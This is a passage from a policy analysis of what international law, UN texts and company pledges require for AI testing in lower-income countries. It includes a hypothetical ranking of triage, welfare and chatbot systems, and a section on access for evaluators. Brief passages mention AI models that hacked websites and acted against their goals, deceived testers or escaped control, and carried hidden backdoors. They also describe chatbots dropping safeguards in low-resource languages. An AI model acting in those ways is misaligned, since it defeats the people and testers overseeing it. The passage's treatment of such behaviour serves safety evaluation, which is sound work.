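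General Comment 25 on science (2020) provides part of the basis for that inference. It was issued by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the 18 experts who monitor the Covenant. The Committee counts scientific knowledge among the "benefits" of science, alongside products such as vaccines. It says developed states should contribute to science in developing countries, for example by funding research and training there. It also says states should require large technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence, and should regulate the conduct abroad of multinationals they can control. On this reading, test results in the national language are a benefit of science, and the developer's home state should require the developer to check for the language gap. A general comment is an interpretation that courts and governments often give weight, but no state has to accept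 it.

The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the state with the most influence over frontier developers has no obligations under article 2(1). China ratified in 2001, and Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea are also parties. The clearest duty probably falls on the health ministry's own state, if it has ratified. Article 12 recognises the right to health, and even a poor government will find it hard to justify giving its citizens an unchecked medical chatbot under that article.

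Rich parties also dispute how far article 2(1) obliges them to assist others. During UN talks in 2005 on a complaints procedure for the Covenant, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Canada, France and Portugal called international assistance an important moral obligation but denied that it was a legal entitlement. The Committee has held since 1990 that all states, particularly those able to assist others, are obliged to cooperate for development. The word "undertakes" is binding, which supports the Committee's view, but the Covenant specifies no sum, recipient or form of help, so a rich state that pays for vaccines but not for AI testing has plausibly complied.

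### A treaty on AI that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Legal scholars generally call it the first binding international treaty on AI. Unlike the Covenant, it mentions testing. Under article 16, parties must adopt measures on AI risks which "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. Article 20 requires them to promote expert skills among the people who assess those risks. Article 26 requires each party to have independent oversight bodies with the powers, expertise and resources they need. The treaty does not require audits, but a body with those powers could carry them out.

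If the ministry's state joined, the treaty would cover the chatbot, because it applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private companies, parties must declare whether they will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

The duty to help other countries is much weaker. Parties must cooperate to achieve the treaty's purpose, but article 25 only encourages them, "as appropriate", to assist states that have not joined. This matters because no lower-income country has signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the EU, the United States, Japan and Uruguay. The poorest signatories, such as Ukraine and Bosnia and Herzegovina, are upper-middle-income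 countries.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU, which is not a member, ratified in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports that no other party had ratified by September. The EU has also declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through its AI Act, for systems sold, supplied or used in the EU. The declaration does not cover a developer that sells a model to a health ministry in Africa.

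Signing does have some legal effect. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio uses the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for such a treaty, because states gain a reputation for supporting binding rules while the system for monitoring them is not yet operating. A slow parliament may explain some of the delay. Another possible reason is that once the treaty enters into force, a conference of the parties could gradually settle what its vague clauses require, though it could not punish anyone. At present, each government can decide for itself what a phrase like "where appropriate" means.

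### General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted without a vote its first resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, which the United States had proposed. The resolution mentions evaluation and testing, and encourages states to promote measures to find and reduce the risks of AI systems before deployment. It also calls on states to help developing countries gain fair access to the benefits of safe AI. These passages are largely separate, so an official has to combine them to read the resolution as asking rich states to help poor ones test AI systems.

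Resolution 78/311, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted in July 2024, is about capacity-building in developing countries. It lists policy exchanges, knowledge-sharing, technical assistance, training, joint research and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". Testing would fit under several of these headings. But a donor could follow the resolution by paying only for coding courses, and the owner of a technology can refuse to transfer it, since the terms must be mutually agreed.

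World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future. In the Compact, which is not a treaty, governments commit to help build capacities, especially in developing countries, to "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems. The commitment on governing matters to regulators because they cannot govern a system without some way to check it. The Compact also calls on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence and to commit to auditable public reports. This passage was already in a draft that *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (Bailliet, 2024) summarised for the UN. It covers audits of what companies publish about themselves, but does not call on them to let foreign regulators examine their models.

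UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in 2021, mentions audit more directly than the later General Assembly resolutions. It calls for oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence mechanisms. Like the resolutions, it is a recommendation. An official who wants to show that governments have accepted audit as a normal part of AI policy would do better to cite it first.

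### The Geneva dialogue

The Compact led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarized the discussions. Governments did not negotiate a text, and no state promised anything by attending.

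The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise and its wider effects, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. None of the four mentions evaluation or audit. The closest references are to building capacity as well as access, and to gaps in "technical and institutional capacity".

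According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, Costa Rica's speaker argued that global evaluation frameworks could not leave out Spanish variants, Portuguese, Indigenous and Creole languages. The speaker also called for a minimum level of compatibility between countries' testing and incident reporting. eTrade for all, a UN-linked partnership on digital trade, reported from another session that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. At that session, Urvashi Aneja, who directs the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, said the lack of oversight capacity was among the least-discussed AI divides.

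Advocates had wanted something firmer. Six months earlier, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a roadmap for the Dialogue, with a common framework for testing frontier models as its first annex. At the meeting, the *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called on states to carry out their existing commitments, with money and measurable progress. That seems a better reading of the problem than a call for more declarations, because the Compact already covers the capacity to govern AI, but nobody has said how much help would fulfil that promise.

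*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Most other groups ranked safety first. Evaluation capacity serves both priorities, so an official can defend it to either side. Officials may have little time to do so in this forum, because the General Assembly has mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

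### Solidarity as a right

Successive independent experts, appointed by the UN Human Rights Council but serving in a personal capacity, have drafted a declaration on the right to international solidarity. The revised version that Obiora Okafor presented in 2023 would entitle individuals and peoples to take part in and benefit from an international order in which everyone can realise their rights, and it would give states matching duties to cooperate. Its closest clause on technology, article 8(3), would require states to take steps, within their capacities, to protect physical and virtual spaces of communication, including access to the internet. A duty to share AI testing tools would be hard to derive from that clause.

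The declaration was still a draft when Bailliet, who succeeded Okafor, cited it in 2024, and it would not be a treaty even if the General Assembly adopted it. Western members of the Human Rights Council have regularly voted against resolutions on solidarity. They generally argue that solidarity is a moral principle or political commitment, that individuals hold human rights mainly against their own governments, and that a right held by "peoples" is too vague to apply. Supporters reply that poverty and pandemics cross borders, and that a government cannot secure its citizens' rights alone if the causes of these problems lie abroad. An official can cite the draft as evidence of what many developing countries want, but not as law.

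Bailliet applied the idea to AI in her first report to the General Assembly, in July 2024. She found that most national standards on fairness in AI were aspirational, non-binding or in draft, often with no institution to enforce them. One exception she gave was a draft code of practice from Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, which would have organisations document their fairness evaluations and the steps they take against bias. She also described a basic lack of trust between civil society groups in the Global South and technology companies in the North.

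Several of her recommendations, which she wanted adopted within five years, bear on testing:

- Governments and companies that use AI to process data or make decisions should set up independent, external and systematic audits and human rights impact assessments, covering bias in training, algorithms and decisions.
- In cases of alleged discrimination or other rights violations, the burden of proof should fall on the institution or company, which would have to show how it used the AI.
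- The United Nations should create a platform where civil society groups from North and South can discuss AI with companies and officials.
- The United Nations should create a fund to support large language models in all languages.

The recommendation therefore explicitly covers audits, and Bailliet addresses it to companies as well as states. But each institution would arrange its own audits, and any that it paid outsiders to do would be second-party audits in the sense used earlier, however independent the auditors were. The burden-of-proof rule could also hurt a poor ministry by requiring it to produce records about the chatbot that its supplier may never have provided. Bailliet does not recommend that rich states share test tools, auditors or model access with poorer ones. The proposed fund would help build models, which would then need testing. People who cite the report as proof of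 a duty to share evaluation capacity are therefore going beyond its recommendations.

### Do companies have to test in every market?

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the main international standard for companies. The Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. Under them, states must protect people from abuses by business, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. Companies' responsibility to respect human rights applies everywhere, to every company, whatever local law requires. It is a standard of expected conduct, and the Principles expressly create no new obligations in international law.

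To meet it, a company carries out human rights due diligence. It assesses the actual and potential harms connected with its business, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports how it dealt with the harms. It should consult the people affected and repeat the process as its products and markets change. The Principles do not mention AI evaluation, but it is difficult to see how a company could assess a language model's harms or track a correction without tests of some kind.

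That does not require a company to run a full evaluation in every market. The scale of due diligence depends on the severity of the possible harm, and a company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. Severity means how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. A developer with customers in 150 countries could reasonably begin by finding out where people use its model for health, policing or welfare decisions, and in which languages. It could then test thoroughly in those places and lightly, or not at all, where people mostly use the model to edit emails.

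The ministry's chatbot would be near the top of that list. A wrong answer about a feverish child can be fatal, and the developer knows, or can find out, what the local firm is building with its model. Under the Guiding Principles, a developer whose model is linked to harm through a customer should use its influence to prevent that harm. If the developer contributed to the harm itself, for instance by advertising the model for medical use in a language it had never checked, it should also help to provide a remedy. The developer need not do all the testing, since the firm and the ministry know the patients better. A contract could have them run the tests and require the developer to pay. If nobody can test, the developer could warn against medical use or refuse to support it. The Principles hardly allow a company to treat the absence of tests as evidence that there is no risk.

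The Principles allow a company with a very large number of business relationships to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. Developers can therefore argue, with some support, that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to foresee. This is a fair excuse for missing an obscure use in a small market, but not for missing a health service that a government has publicly launched.

These commitments are weakly enforced. The OECD has built the same kind of due diligence into its guidelines for multinational companies, and governments that adhere to them, including the United States, have contact points that hear complaints. The contact points can mediate and publish a statement but cannot order a company to do anything. The EU went further with a 2024 directive on corporate due diligence, which Bailliet welcomed for its complaint procedures, but it has since narrowed and delayed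 the law. The directive also generally does not cover a product's effects on its end users, so the chatbot's patients would probably gain little from it. Guidance for AI companies is still developing. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports the July launch of a project by the UN human rights office and the consultancy BSR on building due diligence into AI product design.

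Companies made a more specific promise at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced and leading companies endorsed. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. One commitment concerns data on how people use AI at work. The other is entitled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

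*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the language pledge in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments as a clear though non-binding requirement that providers evaluate their models in multiple languages. The Indian ministry's description, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is softer and centres on "efforts to ensure effectiveness" when people use AI in different languages, cultures and practical settings. The Sunday Guardian reports that companies will collaborate on flexible tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages and regions, and Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that they can choose their own tools and methods. The three news reports quote or paraphrase the ministry, so an official who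 means to rely on the pledge should ask a signatory for the text it signed.

As the ministry words the pledge, a company could keep it by helping to build a benchmark in Hindi and Tamil without ever testing the language this health chatbot uses. Effectiveness also doesn't guarantee safety, since a model might answer most questions fluently in a language and still give dangerous advice about overdoses. The pledge is still useful in a negotiation. The ministry can ask a signatory which languages it has tested since February, how it tested them, and whether it will share the results. A company that has publicly endorsed multilingual evaluation will find it awkward to call these questions unreasonable.

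Governments at the summit endorsed a separate political declaration on using AI "for growth and good". The declaration does not make the company pledge binding.

### What is owed, pledged and inferred

Advocates often argue from the Covenant to a legal duty to provide evaluation capacity. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Everyone has a right to the benefits of scientific progress, and AI is one of its applications.
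2. People benefit from an AI system only if it is reasonably safe for them.
3. A country cannot know whether a system is safe for its people without the capacity to test it.
4. Parties to the Covenant must assist one another in realising its rights.
5. So rich parties must help poorer ones acquire the capacity to test AI.

The second premise is reasonable for medical advice. The third is too strong, since a country could sometimes rely on another authority's tests. The conclusion would not follow even if all the premises were true, because a donor with a duty to assist can still choose among vaccines, schools, laboratories and AI testers. Still, the argument shows that funding evaluation capacity is a legitimate way to fulfil the Covenant, which may be enough to persuade a sympathetic donor.

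The ministry could sort its own claims like this:

| Claim | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Our government must protect patients who use its chatbot | Legally owed, if the state has ratified the Covenant | Depends partly on available resources |
| Covenant parties must cooperate to realise its rights | Legally owed | Parties dispute any duty to give aid, and choose its form |
| Governments will help us build capacity to govern AI | Politically pledged in the Global Digital Compact | No amount or deadline |
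| Signatory companies will work on multilingual evaluation | Politically pledged in New Delhi | Companies choose the tools and methods |
| The developer must test its medical use in our language | Inferred from the Guiding Principles, and persuasive | No court will enforce it on that basis |
| The developer's home state must make it test abroad | Inferred, with support from General Comment 25 | The United States is not a party to the Covenant |
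| Rich states must share test tools or pay our testers | Inferred | No text imposes this duty |

Lawyers disagree about whether a developer's home state must regulate the developer's conduct abroad. The official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights says that human rights law allows states to regulate what their companies do abroad but does not generally require it. General Comment 25, which the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights issued nine years later, takes a stricter view. A government can cite either text to support regulating its developers' exports, but it can also cite the commentary to justify not regulating them.

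Domestic law and contracts give the ministry firmer rights than anything in the table. If the ministry's contract requires the local firm to test the chatbot in the national language and hand over the results, a court can hold the firm to that. The firm may then have to demand the same from the developer. International texts are more useful for persuading a supplier to accept such a clause than for replacing it.

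### Why some governments resist binding duties

The United States is the most important opponent. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected international bodies' attempts to assert central control over AI. At Geneva, according to Tanner and colleagues, the American speaker stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. At home, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but expressly states that it creates no mandatory licence. Since the US government does not require its own developers to submit to testing for its own benefit, it is unlikely to accept a treaty that would require them to do so for other countries.

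Other governments share the American position, and some of the reasons have merit. Parliaments want to control aid budgets. A duty with no defined content is hard to perform and invites repeated complaints of breach. AI changes quickly, so a treaty could oblige states to supply tests that have become useless. Governments may also sign a voluntary text when they would reject a binding one, and a pledge that includes the United States and China could bring poor countries more help than a treaty without them. But voluntary help can stop when a government changes, and a regulator cannot hire staff for ten years on the basis of a communiqué.

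China's position is less clear. It sponsored the resolution on capacity-building and is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed by July. But its resolution is as voluntary as the American one. Lower-income governments also have reasons to be cautious about duties to test and audit, because these would bind them too and many would not welcome foreign inspectors in their ministries.

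Rich states have accepted binding duties to help poorer ones when they got something in return. Article 66.2 of the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property requires developed members, including the United States, to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. Developed members agreed to this as part of a bargain that protected their companies' patents and copyrights around the world. The duty does not guarantee that help arrives, and the least developed countries have complained for years that much of what rich members report under the article has little to do with them. But it gives them a yearly forum for complaints, where they could ask why none of the incentives cover tools for testing AI.

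## Deciding what a country must be able to check for itself

Governments have promised to help lower-income countries govern AI, but none of their treaties or pledges specifies which systems those countries should be able to test. Each country has to work that out before it asks for help. If it asks only for "evaluation capacity", a donor may offer a course on frontier models when the country's most urgent problem is a simple statistical model that decides which families get a cash grant.

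### Using, adapting or building AI

The UN's scientific panel published a brief on capacity-building in November 2026, just before a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel finds that countries can use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, and that they should choose according to the problem, their resources and national priorities. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly recommends that countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages, institutions and data, and move on to more ambitious work as skills and infrastructure grow.

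What a country has to check depends on how it obtains its AI systems. A ministry that uses a foreign chatbot mainly has to check the chatbot's answers. A local firm that adapts an open-weight model must also test its own changes, because further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards. A country that builds a model from scratch has no earlier tests to rely on.

The panel treats the ability to evaluate and govern AI as a capacity in its own right. According to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, this ability helps determine whether a country benefits from AI, alongside expertise, data and institutions. A government therefore shouldn't expect it to follow automatically from buying computers or training programmers. The panel also judges that data has the highest reuse value of any investment but currently attracts the least funding.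 For example, real questions from clinics could help a local firm adapt a model and help a regulator test it, provided that the same questions aren't used for both.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN treats AI adoption as a prerequisite for development, which could deepen reliance on foreign providers. The brief's support for local models partly addresses this concern, but a country can also decide not to use AI for a task.

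### A procedure in four steps

1. List the AI systems in use.
2. Rank them by how gravely they could harm people and how many people they affect.
3. Ask whether a test result from abroad would hold in local conditions.
4. Use others' results, adapt their tests, or test at home.

The list is hard to make because officials tend to think of chatbots and forget back-office software. The Tribune's *Developing nations should adapt AI locally, avoid costly systems built from scratch* reports the World Bank's finding that many of the substantial gains in public services came from predictive AI behind the scenes. Kenya's judiciary, for example, uses an algorithm to allocate more than 10,000 cases a year among over 1,500 mediators, and few of the people in those cases are likely to know about it. Searching contracts and donor projects, and asking how each office decides who gets a mediator, a bed or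 a grant, works better than asking ministries whether they use AI. Each entry should record the system's supplier, version and languages, the decision that depends on it, and who could switch it off.

Nobody knows a system's local error rate before testing it, so the ranking has to use a plausible range. It should give more weight to irreversible harms and to decisions that people cannot refuse or appeal.

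For the third step, officials can compare the foreign test with local use on four points: the version of the system, the language, the people and the data about them, and the surrounding law and institutions. The last is easy to miss. Orembo (2026) observes in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that proposals for AI safety may assume working courts, strong data protection authorities, reliable electricity and a press able to expose failures. Where courts work poorly, someone may lose a year's income to an error that a court in another country would correct within a week.

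A country can use a foreign test result if its own conditions don't differ in any relevant way. If the method is sound but the conditions differ, it can adapt the test. It has to test at home when the correct answer depends on national law or data. Before paying for any test, it should ask which result would change its decision about the system. If none would, it should spend the money on something else.

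### Three systems in one small country

A hypothetical lower-middle-income country has two million people, 1.2 million of whom use the internet. People there use a general chatbot from a foreign frontier developer. Its main hospitals use an imported triage tool, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, and its welfare ministry uses a scoring model that a local firm built from a national household survey. The figures are invented, except for the rate of chatbot use, which comes from Rediff's *World Bank* (2026). It reports that in April 2025, 4.7 per cent of internet users in lower-middle-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries and nearly 25 per cent in high-income countries. At 4.7 per cent, this country would have about 56,000 users, though the figure is probably higher by now.

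| System | People affected in a year | Gravest likely harm | Would a foreign result hold? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage tool | 40,000 emergency patients | Death after a missed emergency | Partly | Adapt the foreign test |
| Welfare-scoring model | 50,000 households entitled to a grant | Months without money for food | None exists | Test at home |
| General chatbot | About 56,000 users | Dangerous advice in a crisis | For some questions | Mostly use or adapt others' work |

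The triage tool should probably come first, because its errors can cause deaths, which cannot be reversed. Suppose a foreign study found that the tool recognised 95 per cent of urgent cases. If one in ten of the 40,000 patients is urgent, the tool would miss 200 urgent cases a year at that rate. But the local hospitals see more malaria, and their nurses often lack the equipment to take every reading the tool needs. If it recognises only 85 per cent of urgent cases there, it would miss 600 a year.

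The hospitals can find out by repeating the foreign study on their own records. Doctors would select 400 past patients who turned out to be urgent and check how the tool would have sorted them. If the tool correctly identifies 85 per cent of urgent patients, the study's result would usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of that figure, so the hospitals would be unlikely to mistake it for 95 per cent. The records will leave out patients who were sent home and died there, so the true rate may be lower than the study finds.

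Even a tool that is as accurate locally as it was abroad could give a larger share of false alarms. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of urgent patients and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. In a foreign hospital where one patient in five is urgent, 54 per cent of the flagged patients are urgent. In a local hospital where only one in ten is urgent, the share falls to about 35 per cent, and overworked nurses may start to ignore the warnings.

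The welfare model would come first if the ministry ranked only by the number of people affected, since 50,000 households may mean 250,000 people. No foreign result can help, because the model is used only in this country and national law defines who is entitled. Suppose 120,000 households apply and the model rejects 70,000. If it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 50,000 entitled households, 2,500 lose the grant. If it wrongly rejects 15 per cent, 7,500 do. Government statisticians could visit 600 rejected households, chosen at random, and assess each against the law. They would expect to find about 21 entitled households if the error rate were 5 per cent and about 64 if it were 15 per cent. This check requires a survey team and the model's scores, but not a supercomputer or a frontier developer's permission.

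The welfare model is narrow, local and cheap, but it could still leave thousands of families without money for food. This also qualifies the panel's view, reported by Xinhua, that countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrow, task-specific systems or adapting open models, with guardrails in place for frontier ones. That view is plausible for the dangers of frontier models.

Officials need to assess the chatbot's risks in different ways. They can use foreign results on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, because the answer is much the same everywhere. To find out whether it refuses dangerous requests in the national language, they need an adapted test, which native speakers would have to help write. A few officials could check locally, probably within a week, whether it gives the right emergency number and the current rules for registering land.

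Even a country that mostly uses others' results needs someone who can read a test report and notice when the tested version is no longer in use. It also needs people to keep the list up to date and test the systems that nobody else uses. A country of this size could plausibly begin with five or six people, as long as somebody with legal authority acts on what they find.

### Future capabilities or present harms?

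This procedure starts from systems already in use, and some researchers would say that it leaves a country unprepared for more powerful ones. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Experts expect such systems within five to ten years, and people everywhere will be able to reach them over the internet.
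2. Many countries in the Global South have weak institutions, frequent armed conflict, economies that depend on cheap labour, and high trust in technology.
3. Highly capable AI would make each of these weaknesses more dangerous.
4. So these countries should try to influence its development now, while they still can.

The paper describes six risks: lost livelihoods, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death caused by AI that pursues its own goals. Its evidence for existing weaknesses is often good, such as the more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in Africa alone in 2017. The evidence on trust is weaker, since one of the main surveys covered Brazil, China, India and South Africa, of which only India is lower-income. The third premise is mostly inferred from expert forecasts.

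Some of those forecasts look stronger than they did in 2024. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the Bridgetown summit grew out of concern about AI models that had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people gave them. The UN panel's July report, as Onmanorama (2026) summarises it, warns that evidence about AI may come too late to act on, which is a reason not to wait for proof.

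Abungu and his co-authors recommend expert study groups, policies that address highly capable AI specifically, and coalitions to press companies and Western governments. None of this requires a national laboratory. An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), explains where such countries might have influence. Some may host data centres that train advanced models, or supply the workers whose feedback shapes them. Others could influence international negotiations, as developing countries did over climate change and drug patents. But the paper's main examples are India, Singapore and Brazil, and a country of two million people would have to rely mostly on coalitions. The paper also explicitly sets local harms aside, so it gives no reason to rank them lower.

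Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, calls the frontier risks legitimate but thinks the international agenda gives them too much attention. She separates model risks, such as deception or help with weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system on real people. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a new country, because the people and institutions around it are different. Her examples include credit scores that exclude informal workers, welfare systems with no appeal, and medical translation in an untested language.

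Her argument needs no forecast, which is its great advantage. But she gives kinds of harm and not rates, so an official can't use her article to decide whether credit scoring or medical translation is the bigger problem. She would reply that the rates are missing because few people in these countries have the means to measure them. Abungu and his co-authors lend this some support. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society by late 2024. (This may overstate the gap, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta that July to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts.)

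Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, address finance ministers who think that safety of either kind slows development. Adan also co-wrote the 2023 paper on catastrophic risk, so the camps are not entirely separate. The article uses three cases from outside AI:

- In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost the economy about 2.4 per cent of annual GDP.
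- The Philippines spent over $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated, and the article blames neglect of local risks.
- In Kenya, the mobile money service M-PESA spread widely because, the article argues, institutional backing and robust security reassured its users.

Costa Rica's experience shows that a digital failure can be very expensive for a smaller economy, but it does not show that AI testing would have prevented the failure. Bataan is a good argument for checking a technology against local conditions before paying for it, though politics and the Chernobyl disaster also helped stop the plant. M-PESA had a dominant phone company and a large network of agents behind it, and the article does not separate their effect from that of security. Together, the cases make it plausible that safety work supports development, but they do not measure the return on a dollar spent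 testing AI, which a finance minister would want to know.

Asking what a small country could do with each kind of result makes much of this dispute easier to resolve. If its testers found that a frontier model could plan a cyberattack, the government could warn others but could not stop the attack. The minister could, however, suspend the welfare model the same day if testers found that it rejects eligible families. Most of the testing budget should therefore go to deployed systems, with perhaps one person on the team following frontier results and working with other governments.

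A country can also prepare for highly capable AI in ways other than evaluation, such as by building incident response teams. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 such teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A hospital under cyberattack needs a team that can restore its records, whether or not anyone in the country has tested the model used in the attack.

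### Could developers make AI safe for everyone at source?

The strongest objection to national capacity is that developers and their home states are better placed to solve the problem, because they have the access, the experts and the legal power. A developer that removes a dangerous flaw before release protects users in every country at once, while 100 small testing teams would repeat each other's work and could not fix the flaws they found. On this view, poor countries should keep their money for clinics and press the states that host developers to do their job.

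Abungu et al. concede much of this. They write that domestic measures may have "limited usefulness" against highly capable AI, because people can get around a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres may be abroad. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also placed responsibility where the technology is made, telling the Bridgetown summit that "Safety must travel with the technology". Head Topics reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, the investor Jaan Tallinn wants laboratories to slow their race towards superintelligence, a slowdown that only the companies and their governments could bring about.

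How far the objection succeeds depends on the failure:

| Failure | Would safety work at source catch it? |
|---|---|
| A model can help someone plan a biological or cyber attack | Often, since the capability is much the same everywhere |
| A model deceives its testers or escapes human control | Perhaps; host states have the best access, but the methods are immature |
| A chatbot drops its safeguards in a low-resource language | Only if the developer tests in that language |
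| A chatbot gives another country's rules on land or benefits | Rarely |
| A triage tool fails when nurses cannot take every reading | Not without data from those hospitals |
| A welfare model rejects families whom the law entitles | No, because it has no foreign developer |

The objection is right about dangerous general capabilities, and a lower-income country would waste money by building its own laboratory to test for them. It is wrong about the last three rows, where faults come from a poor fit between a system and the place where it is used. Host states could require developers to test in every market. That might be fair, and it would change who pays, but developers would still need local nurses, lawyers and records to run the tests. Such a rule would not cover the welfare model.

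WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for both comparable assessments across countries and a stronger capacity in each country to test AI in its local context. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank, who spoke in the same discussion as Tallinn, argued that developing countries need this capacity early, with partners in advanced economies, so that they can build safety into systems before large-scale deployment.

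Safety at source also requires buyers to trust assessments that developers largely run themselves. A small country can't repeat those assessments, but it can do an inexpensive spot check. Native speakers could translate 50 requests that the model refuses in English and see how many it answers in the national language. If it answers ten, the government can take those ten cases to the developer, and every other country where the language is spoken can use the result.

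## Getting access to models and to information about them

Anyone with an ordinary account can run the spot check of 50 translated requests. Answering other questions about a model requires more access than an account provides, and the developer usually decides who gets it. An official who asks for "access" without saying what it is for may well get a refusal or access that is useless for the purpose.

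### What each level of access can show

Developers publish documents about their models, often called system cards, that report test results and describe the training data in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for instance, records that Anthropic acquires data through web crawling, licensing, human annotators, its own products and internal generation. An official can search such documents for the languages and uses that the developer tested. If the national language is missing, the ministry can ask the developer about it, though the omission doesn't prove that nobody tested it. Readers also can't check the claims themselves.

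Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort what developers could tell evaluators about training data into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. They class each language's share of the data as comprehensive disclosure, and they found no frontier company that had gone beyond the minimal level. The share in its own language may be the most useful fact about the training data for the health ministry. The ministry could sensibly request it, because a rival developer could learn very little from it.

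Black-box access can show that a failure happens and roughly how often, but it is much worse at showing that a failure doesn't happen. Suppose testers ask the chatbot 300 questions about overdoses and get no dangerous reply. A chatbot that fails once in 100 questions would still pass that test about one time in 20, so the testers can only say that the rate is probably below 1 per cent. They would need about 3,000 questions to say with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

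The ministry is better placed than most outsiders to get information about the chatbot. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that an organisation that deploys another company's model can hold the logs, the instructions to the model and the documents the model looks up. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs and outputs. If the chatbot tells a mother to wait and her child dies, good records show what she typed, how the translation step rendered it and which version of the model answered. Keeping these records costs little, but someone has to require the local firm to do so before anything goes wrong.

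Some developers give researchers credits for free or cheaper use of a model. Credits let researchers ask more questions but don't give them any other kind of access, and they matter less for simple tests than applicants tend to assume. If 3,000 questions and answers come to three million tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) and the price is $10 per million, running the test costs $30. Paying nurses to grade the replies costs far more. Credits are more useful for tests in which an AI agent works for hours on each task.

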